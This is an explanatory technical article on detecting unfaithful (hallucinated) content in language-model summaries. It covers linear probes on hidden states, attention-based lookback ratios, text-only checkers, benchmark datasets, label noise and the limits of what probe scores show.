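# Detecting unfaithful summaries with probes, and whether language models can learn to perceive their own errors

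## What is a faithfulness error, and what does a probe read?

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, write fluent summaries, but some of those summaries contain details that the source does not support. Researchers call such a detail a hallucination or, more exactly, a faithfulness error. The usual way to find one is to compare the summary with its source, but researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a language model computes as it processes a text. The probe estimates from those numbers whether the source supports the summary. When a probe succeeds, the model contains information that separates supported from unsupported text. In the operational sense that suits this research, a model perceives an error if it contains such information,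 whether or not it acts on the information or can report it.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A faithfulness error is a claim in a summary that the source does not support. Suppose a short news article reads: "Canberra's light rail will close for three weeks in July while engineers replace 400 metres of track. Buses will run in its place." A summary begins: "Light rail in Canberra, the capital of Australia, will close in July." The phrase "the capital of Australia" is true, but it is a faithfulness error because nothing in the article supports it. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, while factuality is agreement with the world, so a summary can also be faithful but false. If "three weeks" were a misprint for "three months", a summary that repeated "three weeks" would be both.

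Here are three candidate summary sentences for the same article:

- "Canberra's light rail will shut for three weeks in July." The article supports this.
- "Canberra's light rail will shut for five weeks in July." This contradicts the article, which makes it an intrinsic error.
- "Canberra's light rail will shut in July after a string of breakdowns." The article neither supports nor contradicts the breakdowns, which makes them an extrinsic error. The phrase about the capital of Australia is extrinsic too.

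In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn the definition into a test a person can apply. A claim is faithful to a document if a generic reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. It is a hallucination if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or if the reader cannot verify it there.

Everything above concerns a text that already exists. A model's propensity to fabricate is a separate quantity, the probability that it will write a summary containing a faithfulness error when given a source and an instruction. We can learn little about this probability from one bad summary.

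### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "five" in a summary can reflect the "three" in the article above it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

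Researchers can probe a model on a summary whether or not the model wrote it. They run the article and the finished summary through the model and record its hidden states without generating any text, a procedure known as forced decoding. They choose a layer and reduce the summary's hidden states at that layer to one vector h, for instance by taking the last token's hidden state or averaging over all the tokens.

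A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in h:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any score z to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that the text is unsupported. For example, suppose a toy hidden state has two numbers, h = (1.2, −0.5), and the probe has w = (1.5, −2) and b = −1.6. The weighted sum is 1.5 × 1.2 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8. Adding b gives a score of 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the probe flags the text.

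The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, each of which pairs a hidden state h with a label y, which is 1 for unsupported text and 0 for supported text. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them to reduce a penalty, which is −log(p) when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. In the toy case the penalty is 0.26 if the text is unsupported and 1.46 if it is supported, so a mistake is penalized much more than a correct prediction made with the same confidence. Each adjustment moves w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, and b by the same multiple of (y − p). If y = 1 and the multiple is 0.1, one adjustment raises the score from 1.20 to about 1.26. The values settle after many passes over the examples. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training set perfectly and still be useless on other texts, so the researchers test it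 on texts that were not used in training.

Some examples contain organic errors, which a model made while writing normally. Others contain synthetic errors, which researchers inserted by editing a summary or its source. Synthetic errors are easy to produce and label reliably, but they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

### Three ways to score a detector

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty text higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Suppose a detector gives three faulty summaries scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The faulty summary scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

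F1 and balanced accuracy need a threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of errors caught), or 2PR/(P + R). Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on faithful texts and accuracy on unfaithful texts.

F1 depends heavily on how common errors are, so an F1 score means little without the error rate. In one widely used set of older summaries, 91% are marked as containing an error. A detector that flagged every summary there would have a precision of 0.91, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing. On a set where only 3% of items have errors, the same detector would have an F1 of about 0.06.

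### The datasets

Four collections of texts recur in this research.

- CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with summaries of a few sentences, which often keep the article's wording.
- XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. These are far more abstractive, meaning that they reword and condense more, and so, as *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of language models, notes, overlap in wording is a weaker clue to whether a summary is faithful.
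- RAGTruth contains text by large language models, including summaries, in which human annotators marked each unsupported span of words. Its name comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents supplied to it.
- FaithBench contains 750 summaries, written by ten language models from 75 passages, with doubtful spans sorted by annotators into "questionable", "benign" and "unwanted".

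*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines RAGTruth, FaithBench and four other human-annotated datasets into one test of 6,461 examples, more than half of them summaries. Annotators marked 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries, 15% in FaithBench's and 47% in a set of XSum summaries by four neural systems from 2017 to 2020. Huang and Lane attribute these differences partly to the models that wrote the texts and partly to differing annotation guidelines.

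### How often models make such errors

The largest running count of faithfulness errors comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software. In late 2025 it rebuilt its public leaderboard around about 7,700 unpublished articles, up to 32,000 tokens long, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each model is told to summarise an article without drawing inferences or using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. Vectara counts scores below 0.5 as hallucinations and does not count refusals.

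At the launch, Google's small Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The more capable GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini-3-pro, then newly released, reached 13.6%. All of these models date from 2025, so the numbers are a baseline and probably don't reflect the best current models. Still, they make it hard to argue that the problem fades as general ability grows. Rates were higher for technical articles than for simple ones, and tended to rise with article length.

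These percentages estimate a model's tendency to fabricate under one prompt, according to one detector. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries, those false positives would account for most of the leader's 3.3%. Length also matters, because one bad sentence is enough to fail a summary. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of error, a five-sentence summary would fail about 5% of the time and a twenty-sentence summary about 18%. A model that writes longer summaries will therefore have a higher failure rate even if it makes no more errors per sentence.

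### How well text-only checkers catch them

HHEM is a text-only checker. It judges whether a summary is faithful from the text of the source and the summary, without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the summary. Such checkers are the baseline for any probe. A general-purpose model can do the same job when asked whether the summary is faithful. Its answer, or the probability it assigns to "yes", is called a prompted verdict.

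FaithLens is among the stronger specialised checkers. Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 28,000 examples in which a larger model had explained the correct verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led the original Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful texts. Over twelve tasks, FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100, against 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 82.1 for OpenAI's o3 and 80.7 for MiniCheck, an earlier specialised checker.

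FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 scored higher on summaries from CNN/DailyMail (87.9 to 84.9) and on RAGTruth (89.2 to 86.8). The two differ far more in cost, since 1,200 verdicts cost ten cents with FaithLens and about fifteen dollars with GPT-5.2. Of the twelve tasks, FaithLens scored lowest on XSum, at 79.0, which fits the point about wording overlap.

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 56.3 when prompted for verdicts. The model may have lacked the information, or it may have had it and failed to express it in its answer. Prompted verdicts cannot distinguish between these two cases, which is much of the reason for looking at hidden states.

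Checkers are less accurate when they must identify the exact words at fault, or when the texts differ from their training data. Huang and Lane compared seven methods on their pooled test. A detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth had a word-level F1 of 0.84 on RAGTruth's own summaries, but only 0.47 across all the summaries in the pool. GPT-5-mini, prompted and allowed to reason, was more consistent across tasks, though its F1 on the summaries was 0.50. Even the most capable model they tried missed subtle unsupported content.

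### Why the labels are uncertain

Every score above measures agreement with human labels, and people disagree about what counts as unsupported. "The capital of Australia" is an error under a strict reading of faithfulness, yet many annotators would accept it as common knowledge. FaithBench has a "benign" category for unsupported additions that a reader would accept, but Huang and Lane had to reduce its three categories to a yes or a no to pool it with the rest. People can also disagree about inferences. Someone summarizing the Canberra article might write that passengers face slower journeys in July. This is likely, since buses will replace the trains, but the article doesn't state it, so it would not be allowed under Vectara's prompt.

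Annotators who agree that an error exists may still mark different words. If a summary says "five weeks" where the source says "three weeks", one annotator might highlight "five" and another "five weeks". A detector that flags only "five" then has a word-level F1 of 1 against the first annotator and 0.67 against the second, even though it found the error.

Evidence also suggests that annotators miss errors they would recognise if they looked. Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but collect a single label for the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether those labels follow the rule. They had five open models judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. If one sentence in three is unfaithful, the minimum is 0, as the strict rule requires, while the mean gives partial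 credit of 0.67. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. With the largest model on the HaluEval benchmark, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

Because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the judges' false alarms could be a simpler explanation. They had a person label 492 sentences, and the judges' error rates stayed below the level at which the paper's argument would fail. They also looked at summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the benchmark. In a sample, the reviewer confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as real errors. The sample is small, and many of the errors in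 HaluEval were scraps of website navigation left in the summaries, so lenient reading doesn't fully explain the wrong labels. Still, the results show fairly clearly that some "faithful" labels miss real errors, which matters most for long summaries, where one wrong sentence is easiest to overlook.

Cleaning the test data helps up to a point. Si and colleagues used a revised version of their test data because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabelled. A perfect detector would score about 93% accuracy if 6.6% of the labels were wrong. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) instead first give their automatic judge a few human-annotated summaries of the same source, as examples of what the annotators counted as unfaithful.

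Flawed labels distort both a probe's training and its evaluation. If annotators marked mostly correct summaries as faithful, a probe trained on their labels may learn to detect summaries that are mostly wrong and miss a single false detail in an otherwise accurate one.

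## Can a probe find the unsupported parts of a summary?

A probe can find many of the unsupported parts of a summary if it was trained on summaries like the ones it has to judge. The fullest evidence comes from *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), which trained probes on Llama-2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The model and the detectors compared with the probes are long out of date. But three people checked each text the model wrote, whereas several later studies took their labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

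### Three tasks and two kinds of error

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B write texts for three tasks. To get news summaries, they gave it a CNN/DailyMail article followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, and kept the first three sentences of the output. The model also continued conversations using a supplied sentence of background knowledge, and described restaurants from lists of attributes such as name and price range. The researchers chose the prompts to get a mixture of sound and faulty texts, so the error rates below don't measure how often the model normally fabricates.

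The annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make a text faithful. If an article gave a skier's age as 34 and the summary put him "in his twenties", they were to mark only "twenties". A token counted as an error if at least two of the three annotators had marked it. By this rule, 28% of the 4,684 summaries contained an error, compared with 70% of the dialogue replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions. The annotators often disagreed about whether a summary contained any error. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for the dialogue replies (0.50) and the restaurant descriptions (0.55), where the source is much shorter than a news article.

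These are all organic errors. For synthetic errors in summaries, the researchers used BUMP, an existing set of human-written summaries and copies to which people had added mistakes. For the other two tasks, they changed the source and left the text as it was. For example, a description that mentions a pub becomes unsupported when they delete "pub" from the list of attributes.

### Three probes

Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, and each layer updates a token's vector twice. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector without using other tokens. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of each of these 80 steps.

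Their simplest probe is an ordinary linear probe that judges one token at a time. From h_i, the hidden state of the summary's i-th token, it estimates the probability p_i that this token belongs to an unsupported span. The attention-pooling probe also uses the tokens before it. It replaces h_i with a weighted average of all the summary's hidden states so far:

h̄_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where α_ij = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

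p_i = sigmoid(w·h̄_i)

Both sums run from 1 to i. The list q is learned along with w, and a token gets more weight in the average when its q·h_j is larger. For example, if three tokens have q·h_j values of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. To judge a whole summary, the researchers pooled over all its tokens and trained the probe on one label per summary.

The ensemble probe combines the outputs of all 80 single probes:

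p_i = sigmoid(Σ_m β_m p_i,m)

Here p_i,m is the output of probe m, and a final round of training sets the weights β_m while the 80 probes stay fixed.

### How many errors the probes caught

The best probe, an ensemble of pooling probes, scored an F1 of 0.75 at detecting whether a news summary contained an error. If its precision and recall were equal, it would catch 21 of the 28 faulty summaries in every hundred and raise seven false alarms. The best text-only baseline, an entailment checker called SummaC, scored 0.68, and GPT-3.5, prompted to judge the summaries, scored 0.63. The average log-probability that Llama-2-13B had assigned to its own words scored 0.64, and this method requires no training beyond choosing a threshold. Flagging every summary would have scored 0.44.

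These baselines date from 2020 to early 2024, before checkers such as FaithLens, so the probe's lead of 0.07 over SummaC is weak evidence that it would beat current checkers. On the other tasks, the best probe reached 0.94 for dialogue replies and 0.90 for restaurant descriptions, but faulty texts were so common there that flagging every text would have scored 0.82 and 0.70.

Finding the exact unsupported words was harder. With partial credit for overlapping spans, the best probe's F1 on summaries was 0.55. A linear probe on a single layer reached 0.52, so a weighted sum of that layer's activations captured most of the useful information.

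A professional annotator who had not worked on the labels judged the same test summaries, after studying the training examples and doing a practice round with feedback. This expert scored 0.55 on whole summaries and 0.40 on spans, both well below the probe. These scores don't show that the probe is the better judge of faithfulness, because the labels are the majority view of three people who often disagreed. If two of them overlooked an error and the expert caught it, the expert's flag counts as a false alarm. The probe also learned from more than 3,000 summaries labeled by the same procedure, so it could pick up which errors these annotators tended to mark. Even the log-probability score beat the expert on whole summaries, 0.64 to 0.55, though a model's average confidence in its own words is surely not a better judge of faithfulness than a professional. A fair comparison would have new annotators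 re-examine the summaries on which the probe and the expert disagreed, without knowing which had flagged them.

### Layers, types of error and model size

Information about errors appears early in the model. Single-layer probes came within 5% of their best score as early as layer 4, and their scores generally rose until somewhere between layers 10 and 20. On news summaries, scores rose again in the later layers and peaked at layer 40. Combining all the layers raised F1 on summaries from 0.73 to 0.75, but the gain was not statistically significant. There is therefore no good evidence that different layers hold different information about errors.

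Extrinsic errors were easier to detect than intrinsic ones at every layer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model adds unsupported details (extrinsic errors) when it fails to find the relevant information in the source, and contradicts the source (intrinsic errors) when it misreads it. Extrinsic errors were also 1.8 times as common, so the probes may simply have had more examples to learn from.

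The researchers then used forced decoding to run the 13B model's texts through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three model sizes. The hidden states of a model that only processes the article and the finished summary are therefore just as useful to a probe as those of the model that wrote the summary. The 70B model presumably represents the article better than the smaller models do, but either that doesn't help detect these errors or the noisy labels hide the benefit.

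### Where the probes failed

The probes did much worse on errors from a different source than the ones they were trained on. A probe trained on Llama's own errors had an F1 of 0.17 on the edited summaries in BUMP, while a probe trained on edited summaries scored 0.86 there. Half the BUMP texts are faulty, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67. Unless the first probe's flags were less accurate than chance, its score means that it flagged very few texts and caught only about one error in ten.

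The loss was smaller in the opposite direction. A probe trained on edited summaries scored 0.66 on organic errors, against 0.75 for one trained on organic errors. Part of that gap may come from having less training data, since BUMP is less than half the size of the organic set.

CH-Wang and colleagues point to two differences between the sets. The instructions for marking errors in BUMP differed from their own, and earlier research had shown that deliberately inserted errors are worded differently from those models make by themselves. Another difference is that people wrote the BUMP summaries, while the organic probe was trained only on text Llama wrote. That alone can't explain the sharp drop, because people also wrote the texts in the other two synthetic sets, where the organic probes scored 0.90 and 0.94. An F1 score also can't distinguish a probe that has lost the ability to rank faulty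 summaries above sound ones from one whose threshold is merely far too high, but an AUROC would.

The probes transferred better between some tasks than others. The table shows F1 for probes trained on the same amount of data. The last row follows from the error rates given earlier.

| Training task | Tested on news summaries | Tested on dialogue replies | Tested on restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
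| Same as test | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| News summaries | – | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.67 | – | 0.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.65 | 0.81 | – |
| None: flag every text | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

On dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, probes trained on another task did little or no better than flagging everything. The probe trained on news summaries found almost none of the errors in restaurant descriptions. On news summaries, however, probes trained on the other tasks scored far above 0.44 and came close to the probe trained on summaries.

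CH-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor transfer. Each probe may have fitted features that happen to accompany errors in one dataset, in which case training on many tasks at once might isolate what the errors have in common. Alternatively, errors in different tasks may have no common signal. Training on a mix of two tasks helped very little, but two tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right. The transfer to news summaries suggests that there is some common signal, though it may only be the model's uncertainty. The log-probability score reached 0.64 on summaries, nearly as good as the probes trained on other tasks.

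### Lookback Lens and attention

Attention weights are narrower and easier to interpret than hidden states, which mix together everything a model has computed about a token. Each layer has several attention heads. Whenever the model produces a token, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a summariser is more likely to fabricate when its heads put too little weight on the source and too much on the summary written so far.

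For each head, they calculate a lookback ratio:

LR = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

A_source is the average weight on a token of the prompt, which includes the article, and A_new is the average weight on a token of the summary so far. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and the summary has 20. If a head puts 60% of its weight on the prompt, the averages are 0.0015 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.07. If it puts 90% there, the averages are 0.00225 and 0.005, and the ratio is 0.31. The researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 ratios for each token. They average each head's ratios over a span of text and train a linear classifier on the averages.

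The researchers studied errors that the model made naturally. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and GPT-4o mark the unsupported spans. GPT-4o found such spans in about half the summaries, and people agreed with it 97% of the time on a sample of 70. The researchers did the same for 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents, so they could test whether a probe trained on one task worked on the other.

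Lookback Lens, trained on question answering and tested on summaries, had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the best hidden-state probe and 0.77 for an entailment model from Vectara. But this test used text already cut at the edges of each error, which isn't possible in practice. With a sliding window of eight tokens instead, Lookback Lens fell to 0.66 and the best hidden-state probe to 0.58. Hidden-state probes did better when training and test data both came from CNN/DailyMail summaries, scoring above 0.94 compared with 0.85 for Lookback Lens. Hidden states contain more detail, and a probe can use that detail to fit its training set in ways that don't generalize to other data.

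In the classifier's weights, a higher ratio, meaning more attention to the source, was a sign of faithful text for some heads and a sign of error for others. Neither group alone performed as well as a mixture of the most heavily weighted heads from both. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the first group keeps the text tied to the source, while the second keeps it consistent with itself.

The researchers also used the classifier to choose between continuations. They sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that the classifier rated most faithful, and repeated this to the end of the summary. They compared chunks rather than single tokens because the attention weights at any one step are the same whichever token the model then picks. On 1,000 XSum articles, the number of faulty summaries fell from 510 to 414, although the classifier had trained only on CNN/DailyMail.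 Vectara's entailment model, used in the same way, did about as well but had trained on roughly 700 times as many examples. Hidden-state probes didn't help. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the final summaries, so part of the gain could come from matching GPT-4o's particular judgments, though people again agreed with 97% of its verdicts in a sample.

A classifier trained on one model can also work on another. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B-Chat to the 1,024 heads of the 7B model, which let them use the 7B model's classifier on the 13B model. That classifier, trained on question answering, had an AUROC of 0.74 on spans from summaries, compared with 0.84 for a classifier trained on the 13B model itself.

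### What later studies changed

In early 2025, attention still looked more useful than hidden states for judging summaries. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten kinds of internal measurement on CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama. Attention-based lookback ratios gave an accuracy of 0.83 for Llama and 0.87 for Vicuna, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 for hidden states. Measures based on token probabilities reached at most 0.67.

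Using only the first or last token of a response gave results near chance, while using windows of four tokens with all the features combined gave 0.85 and 0.87. This makes sense for organic errors, which can occur anywhere in a summary.

When trained on CNN/DailyMail, both kinds of classifier did little better than guessing on HaluEval, a collection that mixes questions, dialogues and summaries. Accuracy was 0.54 with lookback ratios and 0.53 with hidden states, and guessing gives about 0.5. Wang and colleagues report identical transfer results for both models, which is probably a copying error, so these numbers are evidence about one model at most.

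Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) tested the 2024 claims about transfer more strictly in *AggTruth*. They trained probes on CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on XSum. The AUROC of a hidden-state probe fell from 0.98 in validation to 0.70 on XSum, and that of a retrained Lookback Lens, which is attention-based, fell from 0.88 to 0.70. Attention therefore had no advantage on XSum, and changing the news dataset removed most of what the hidden-state probe seemed to have learned.

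The retrained Lookback Lens transferred from question answering to summaries about as well as the original, scoring 0.64 on XSum and 0.68 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.66. From summaries to question answering, it scored 0.52, barely above chance, whereas Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.66. Matys and colleagues used a different prompt, and they suspect that the ratio is sensitive to the prompt because it counts attention to the instructions as well as to the article. Their own method, which adds up only the attention to the article, was steadier across datasets. The problem was no easier with the newer models they also tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B. No method trained on CNN/DailyMail exceeded 0.72 on XSum with any of the four models.

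Lookback Lens did worst at marking individual tokens. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) reports that it had an F1 of 0 on RAGTruth's summaries because it labelled nearly everything as sound. Ogasa and Arase replaced the lookback ratio with three other measurements: how much attention a token receives from later ones, how evenly that attention is spread, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. They computed these from a second model's attention as it processed the finished text, and got an F1 of 0.45, slightly above the 0.42 of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

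Lookback ratios can contain information about errors even when a classifier that uses them has an F1 of 0. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) reports that a linear classifier using these ratios has an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth's texts. Only about 6% of the tokens there are errors, so a classifier can rank tokens fairly well and still never give one a probability above 0.5. Itkin raised the AUROC to 0.84 by feeding the same ratios to a small neural network that takes neighbouring tokens into account. The neighbours help because errors come in runs. A token is an error 90% of the time when it follows another error, and 0.6% of the time when it follows sound text. The same kind of network did equally well with features that don't require access to the internals of the model that wrote the text.

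The highest scores in this literature come from tests on synthetic errors. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-4.1 rewrite one sentence of a news summary, either faithfully or with an invented detail. They ran the article and the rewritten text through Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop. The probe's F1 was 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum, and the score fell only slightly when they trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other.

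That transfer is less impressive than it sounds, because the same model wrote the sentences in both sets under the same two instructions. A sentence written to be unfaithful may differ from a faithful one in ways unrelated to the source, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their results. Their probe also had an easier task than searching a whole summary, since it was always applied at the end of the sentence being tested. On stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut, F1 fell to 0.75. The probes of CH-Wang and colleagues transferred badly between edited and organic summaries, so a score of 0.99 on invented details is weak evidence that a probe would detect the errors models make unprompted.

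O'Neill and colleagues also used a probe to change a model's hidden states. They took the weights of a probe on the smaller Gemma-2-2B as a direction and added a multiple of it to the hidden state as the model began a summary. Moving the hidden state far towards "unsupported" raised the share of summaries with errors to 86%. Moving it equally far the other way lowered the share to 35%, but 84% of those summaries repeated themselves. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but it may have as much to do with copying and repetition as with faithfulness, especially since the passages that scored lowest on a similar probe, out of a million ordinary ones, were full of repeated phrases.

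By 2026 researchers were building these measurements into larger systems. *TrueBrief* (2026) combines lookback ratios with the word predictions of intermediate layers to find errors in the summaries of small models, and reports better detection after fine-tuning the models to fabricate less. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical notes, pairs an attention score for each sentence with a text-based check of whether the source supports that sentence. *LEMON* (2026) uses attention maps to train detectors that are meant to work on new models without retraining. It is less clear how much internal measurements add once a detector makes full use of a model's outputs. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), adding hidden states to a strong detector of that kind raised its AUROC on open-ended answers by only about 0.004.

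## What else could explain a probe's high score?

A probe can score well because it has memorised its training examples, because it picks up an uncertainty that the model's output already reveals, or because its test is too easy. Even a well-earned score supports only a limited conclusion, and it helps to separate three claims:

- **Decodability:** a probe can predict from the hidden states whether the source supports the text.
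- **Added value:** the hidden states improve a detector that already uses what is visible from outside, such as the source, the summary and the probability the model gave each word.
- **Use:** what the model writes depends on the information the probe finds.

A probe's high score doesn't show that the hidden state adds anything to the token probabilities, or that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a model writes that Canberra's light rail will close for "five weeks" when the article gives three, and that it gave "five" a probability of only 0.2. The hidden state reflects this low confidence, so a probe can learn to flag the word. But anyone who can see the token probabilities could flag it without the probe. The model might also write the same summary if a researcher erased the information the probe reads.

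How much a probe adds depends on the detector it is compared with. In forced decoding, the hidden states h are a fixed function of the source and the summary, so they can't contain any information about the label y that isn't already in the two texts. Formally, I(y; h) ≤ I(y; source, summary), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A probe can still beat real text-only checkers because the model has already partly compared the two texts, but a better checker could remove that advantage.

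### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself and use the hidden states only to recognise which words it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They studied probes that read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting random labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

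selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network labelled 97.3% of words correctly on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, which uses random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore much better evidence about ELMo, although even this probe memorised most of the random labels. Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

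The control score also depends partly on the hidden states, since a probe can memorise labels more easily when each word's identity is easy to read from them. The test seemed misleading in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but a different check had suggested the opposite.

Control tasks are harder to design for faithfulness than for parts of speech. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. The word "five" can be supported in one summary and unsupported in another, so assigning each word one random label would not imitate the real task.

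*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. A similar control for summaries could shuffle labels among summaries of the same length, because longer summaries are more likely to contain an error.

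### What hidden states add to the output

Most of the summary studies compared probes with one output-based method at a time. Li and colleagues, who found the gain of 0.004 mentioned earlier, combined many output signals into a single baseline. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks, one multiple-choice and one open-ended. In the open-ended task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its catalogue number. An answer counted as an error only if it contained a number that doesn't exist, so a real number for the wrong technique passed.

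The baseline had five parts:

- the answer itself
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the response
- confidence measures, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
- the question

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each of the five parts, and another to combine their scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe about 70% of the way through the model's layers, and retrained only the combining classifier. The table gives AUROCs, and the baseline for both tasks includes the model's full response.

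| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states alone did better on the open-ended task, but they added less to the baseline there. The baseline was already nearly perfect on that task, partly because the same made-up catalogue numbers could appear in both the training and test data. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Adding hidden states closed between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in all four cases, so the small gain of 0.004 is weak evidence that hidden states are redundant.

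The multiple-choice result also shows how much the baseline matters. The gain from hidden states was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option. But Llama usually explained its choice, and adding its full response to the baseline removed about a third of that gain.

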